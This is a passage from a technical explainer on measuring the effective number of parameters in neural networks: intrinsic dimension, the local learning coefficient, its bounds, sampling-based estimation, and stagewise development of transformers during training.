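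They also found that moving along degenerate directions barely changed a network's predictions on training or test inputs. Their inference that these directions hold no additional information about the function is too broad. Belrose and Scherlis found directions that hardly affected ordinary digits but did affect inverted ones, and Merullo and colleagues removed memorised text by deleting low-curvature components. N_eff counts the directions that a particular dataset determines under a particular prior, so a direction it leaves out may still matter for other inputs or for a few examples.

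N_eff also depends on the scale of the weights. For α = 1, N_eff is 0.67 for the two-parameter network at (1, 1) but 0.99 at the equivalent point (10, 0.1). Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

### Training in a random subspace

Intrinsic dimension doesn't require the Hessian at all. Li and colleagues write the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with N rows and d columns, and z contains the only d numbers that training can change. They increase d until the network reaches 90 per cent of the performance of one trained normally, and call that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

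If the solutions form a flat surface of dimension s, a random d-dimensional subspace will almost certainly meet it when d + s is at least N. In three dimensions, for example, a line almost always crosses a plane, but two random lines almost always miss each other. The subspace can reach a solution without containing the top eigenvectors because it has a small component along each of them. These components are enough to correct the steep directions as long as the accompanying movement along the flat directions barely changes the loss.

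A fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits at the 90 per cent level, and a convolutional network with 44,426 parameters needed about 290. The number of dimensions needed is called the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks, it varied by a factor of only 1.33 while the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, so nearly every extra parameter added a redundant direction.

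Matveev and colleagues found that the behavioural recovery rank on the same kind of task grew with network size. The two results are compatible, because the recovery rank concerns the eigenvectors needed to restore one particular trained network, whereas training in a random subspace may end at any network that performs well enough. The 90 per cent threshold is also lenient. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from normal training, the measured dimension varied widely and sometimes nearly equalled the number of parameters.

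Random subspaces need less storage than eigenvectors, which take up more space than the network itself. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two random seeds, so the 750-dimensional network takes up 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793.

Li and colleagues also trained 1,000 small networks directly to see whether they would do as well as the random subspaces. Fully connected networks consistently needed more trainable parameters than the random subspaces, but some small convolutional networks needed almost as few. Part of the saving therefore arises because fully connected networks use parameters inefficiently.

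Some tasks need far fewer dimensions. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks that solve a differential equation reached the same final loss when trained in ten random dimensions as when trained with all their parameters, but they took longer to train.

The method also applies to fine-tuning, with a pre-trained model as θ₀. The result then measures how many adjustments the new task requires given what the model has already learned, so it may be much smaller than the dimension for learning the task from scratch.

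*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the strict intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For a flat set this is N − s, as in the toy problem, but for a curved set it can be larger. In the two-parameter network, the Hessian has rank one along the curve of solutions, but a random line can miss that curve. On the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, for instance, the product w₁w₂ never exceeds ¼, and on nearby lines its maximum is close to ¼, so they miss the curve too. The strict intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, the full number of parameters.

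Araya and colleagues prove that every bounded set of solutions has full intrinsic dimension, because a lower-dimensional plane can always miss it. They suggest making the measure more useful by either accepting a small probability of missing the set or counting points near a solution as solutions. The 90 per cent threshold implicitly does the latter. With or without such a tolerance, intrinsic dimension depends on the shape of the whole set of solutions, which the Hessian at one minimum doesn't determine. A measured value also depends on the optimiser, since gradient descent may fail to find a solution that the subspace contains.

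### How fast a basin shrinks

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's coefficient to a single minimum. Let V(T) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within T of the minimum. As T goes to zero,

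V(T) ≈ c · T^Λ · (ln 1/T)^(m−1),

where Λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a positive integer called the multiplicity and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving T divides the volume by 2^Λ, so it takes about Λ more bits to specify a point in the basin that precisely.

For a quadratic loss of full rank, the volume is proportional to T^(N/2), so Λ = N/2. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect only c. The example spectrum has Λ = 500,505, and Λ would be the same if every eigenvalue were 10.

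For the loss x² + y⁴, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Substituting x = T^(1/2)·a and y = T^(1/4)·b turns the region x² + y⁴ ≤ T into a² + b⁴ ≤ 1, which doesn't depend on T. The area is therefore proportional to T^(1/2) · T^(1/4), and

Λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾.

The quartic direction counts half as much as a quadratic one. If the loss didn't depend on y at all, Λ would be ½.

Now take x²y². All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so the Hessian is zero. Within the square where x and y are between −1 and 1, the loss is at most T wherever |xy| ≤ √T. In the quarter where both are positive, y can take any value up to 1 when x is below √T, and values up to √T/x when x is larger. The area of that quarter is

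√T + ∫ (√T/x) dx = √T · (1 + ½ ln 1/T),

with the integral running from √T to 1. So Λ = ½ and m = 2. A count based on the Hessian would give no effective parameters, whereas 2Λ gives one. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the loss of the two-parameter network when the label is 0, at the point where both weights are zero.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change Λ. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors within fixed limits, so it can alter c but not the exponent. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used against sharpness measures therefore leaves Λ the same. The two-parameter network has Λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

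A low coefficient doesn't mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model computes f₁, the loss grows as (w − 1)², so Λ = ½. Near w = 0, where it computes f₂, the loss grows as w¹⁶ and Λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower coefficient because this particular model can represent it with less precision.

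In Bayesian learning, Λ measures the penalty a basin pays for needing precise parameters. Up to smaller terms, the posterior prefers the basin with the lowest value of

n × loss + Λ ln n.

Suppose one basin has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 100 lower. The posterior gives more weight to the higher-loss basin until the number of training samples, n, reaches about 117,000, and more weight to the lower-loss basin after that. This shift is proven for Bayesian learning, but not for gradient descent.

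### What the rank says about the coefficient

If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r and the network has N parameters, then

r/2 ≤ Λ ≤ r/2 + (N − r)/4.

The lower bound is an older result. The upper bound is Bushnaq's, from 2024, and originally had a 3 in place of the 4.

To prove both, we measure the loss from its value at the minimum and write a displacement as (u, v), where u contains the r components with positive curvature and v the N − r components with zero curvature. Close to the minimum, the curvature in every u direction is at least some positive number a. Since the loss can't go below zero, for any fixed v the points with loss at most T lie within a ball in u of radius √(2T/a). This ball's volume is proportional to T^(r/2), and v stays in a bounded neighbourhood, so the volume of the whole basin is at most a constant times T^(r/2), which gives Λ ≥ r/2.

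For the upper bound, it is enough to find a box that fits inside the basin. The loss has terms of order u², but none of order v² or uv, because the Hessian is zero along v. The largest terms that could remain are of order v³, uv² and v⁴. Let the components of u go up to b·T^(1/2) and those of v up to b·T^(1/3). The u² and v³ terms are then at most proportional to T, and the others shrink faster. If b is small enough, the loss stays below T throughout the box. The box has a volume proportional to

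T^(r/2 + (N − r)/3),

and the basin is at least as large, so Λ ≤ r/2 + (N − r)/3.

At a true minimum, the v³ terms must vanish, because the loss would otherwise fall below its minimum on one side. The box can then extend to b·T^(1/4) along v, because the uv² and v⁴ terms are still at most proportional to T there. This replaces the 3 with a 4.

Both bounds are attainable. For x² + y⁴, with N = 2 and r = 1, the bounds are ½ and ¾, and Λ is ¾. The two-parameter network at (1, 1) has the same N and r, but its zero-curvature direction is tangent to a valley of exact solutions, so Λ is ½. The linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has 460 parameters and a Hessian of rank 60, which puts Λ between 30 and 130. When the first layer's weight matrix is invertible, the solutions form smooth valleys and Λ is 30.

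When the rank is much lower than the number of parameters, the bounds are too far apart to be very useful. If the million smallest eigenvalues of the example spectrum were exactly zero, Λ would be between 505 and 250,505. If they were 0.00001 instead, Λ would be 500,505. So Λ changes by at least 250,000 depending on whether those eigenvalues are tiny or zero, and numerical methods usually can't determine which they are for a large network.

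This sensitivity comes from the limit T → 0. At a threshold anyone would use, the basin may shrink much more slowly. With a normal prior of standard deviation σ, the log probability of a quadratic basin is −½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/α), where α = T/σ². Differentiating with respect to ln T gives

exponent at threshold T = ½ Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) = ½ N_eff.

For σ = 1, the exponent for the example spectrum is 959 at T = 0.01 and about 250,500 at T = 0.00001. It approaches 500,505 only when T is far below the smallest eigenvalue. MacKay's count describes how a quadratic basin shrinks at a finite threshold, while the local learning coefficient describes the limit as T approaches zero.

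### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate Λ by letting the parameters wander around the minimum and recording how much the loss rises. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the parameters back towards the starting point with strength γ, and adds random noise. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

Λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at the starting point),

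where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss.

The formula follows from how the volume grows with loss. If V(T) grows as T^Λ, the amount of parameter space at loss T is proportional to T^(Λ−1). The walk visits points at that loss with weight e^(−nβT), so the average of T over the walk is Λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives Λ.

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true coefficients mathematicians have derived. This is the best evidence for the method, although Lau and colleagues had to tune it separately for each range of model sizes, and some runs diverged. They also applied it to ResNet18, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences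 between networks measured in the same way.

The sampler's settings can easily distort an estimate. Steps that are too small keep the walk from spreading out, which makes Λ̂ too low, while steps that are too large can make the loss diverge. If the pull γ is too weak, the walk may escape to a region of lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. If γ is too strong, the pull outweighs the effect of the loss's shape on the walk. The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/ln n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that the sampler works better in practice at other values.

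To choose the settings, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tries many combinations and looks for a plateau, a range in which the estimate no longer depends on the step size. A plateau doesn't show that the estimate has reached the true coefficient. For a quadratic loss, the walk has variance 1/(nβλ + γ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so a long enough walk gives

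Λ̂ = ½ Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ/(nβ)),

which is half of MacKay's count with α = γ/(nβ). *Dynamics of Transient Structure* uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. On the example spectrum, these settings would give about 15,000 rather than 500,505. Even that would take a walk of roughly two million steps, because the parameters spread so slowly along the flattest directions, and the walks in the paper had 4,000. Its settings suit different models, but the example shows that an estimate may largely reflect the steeper directions.

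There is also no general proof that the sampling works. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the existing guarantees require the gradient not to grow too quickly away from the minimum, a condition that fails even for deep linear networks. They tested five samplers on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate sampler adjusted each parameter's step size based on that parameter's recent gradients.

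### Following a transformer through training

The absolute values are uncertain, so the most informative experiments track how the estimate changes under fixed settings. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) did this for a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure.

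| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text |

A fifth stage showed no comparable change. The estimate fell during the third stage, so the model became more degenerate while it acquired a new mechanism. In this sense, the number of effective parameters doesn't always rise as a network learns more.

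A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages. The estimate fell markedly in two of the later stages, while many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these zero weights made the outputs insensitive to many other parameters, which would explain part of the fall.

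They compared the estimated coefficient with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its total curvature in the regression model. These two measures missed three of the four stage boundaries, and at times the curvature fell while the estimated coefficient rose. This is direct evidence that the top eigenvalues don't capture changes in degeneracy. It doesn't show that the sampler measured directions of exactly zero curvature, since a change in the many moderately small eigenvalues could have the same effect.

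The stages were similar across five random seeds, but their boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and what counts as a plateau. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training hasn't reached one. Hoogland and colleagues describe the results as two case studies. Measuring all the checkpoints of the language model took about 200 GPU-hours.

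### Reading the spectrum on the way to a minimum

In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) propose an approach that needs less computation and uses the curvature near a minimum instead of at it. A "dead direction" is one in which the curvature goes to zero as the network approaches the minimum. If the loss grows as t^(2k) at distance t, the curvature shrinks as t^(2k−2), and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to Λ. For y⁴, the second derivative is 12y², which is 0.12 at y = 0.1 and 0.0012 at y = 0.01. The curvature falls a hundredfold when the distance falls tenfold, so 2k − 2 = 2, which gives k = 2 and a contribution of ¼.

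Adding up each direction's contribution to the learning coefficient works where the solutions form a smooth surface. It fails for the loss x²y² at the origin, where the solutions form two crossing lines, the x and y axes. The loss is zero along both axes, so the contributions add up to zero, but the correct coefficient is ½.

Shirodkar and Narayanan measure the spectrum of activations or gradients one layer at a time. In linear networks with a narrow middle layer, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the gradient matrix was about 246 times lower with a dead direction than without one, but at the output end it changed by only 0.3 per cent. This eigenvalue therefore shows which layer has a dead direction, but not how many dead directions there are. To count them, they use the logarithm of the product of the positive eigenvalues. In deeper linear networks, this logarithm fell 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0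 times as fast with two, three and four dead directions as with one, close to the predicted 2, 3 and 4.

They also compared their measures with the known coefficients of 14 linear networks. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98 in absolute value, but simply multiplying the width of the middle layer by the rank of the target function gave 0.99, so they treat this comparison as a basic check. The sampling method recovered the coefficients to within about 1 per cent on average, but only after they calibrated it against the known values.

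For one network with a layer of 500 units, sampling took about 300 times as much compute as the gradient measures and about 130 times as much as the activation measure. The advantage of the gradient measures shrinks in wider layers because the compute needed to find all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the width.

The only nonlinear test across different widths used a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The new measures fell by at least five orders of magnitude as width increased over four settings, while the sampling estimate showed no trend, even with nine times as many steps. The true coefficients are unknown here, so the test doesn't show which method is right. The follow-up paper *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) restricts the method to networks in which a dead direction has already formed. The signatures can detect such directions and, in linear networks, count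 them, but they don't yet give the local learning coefficient of a language model.
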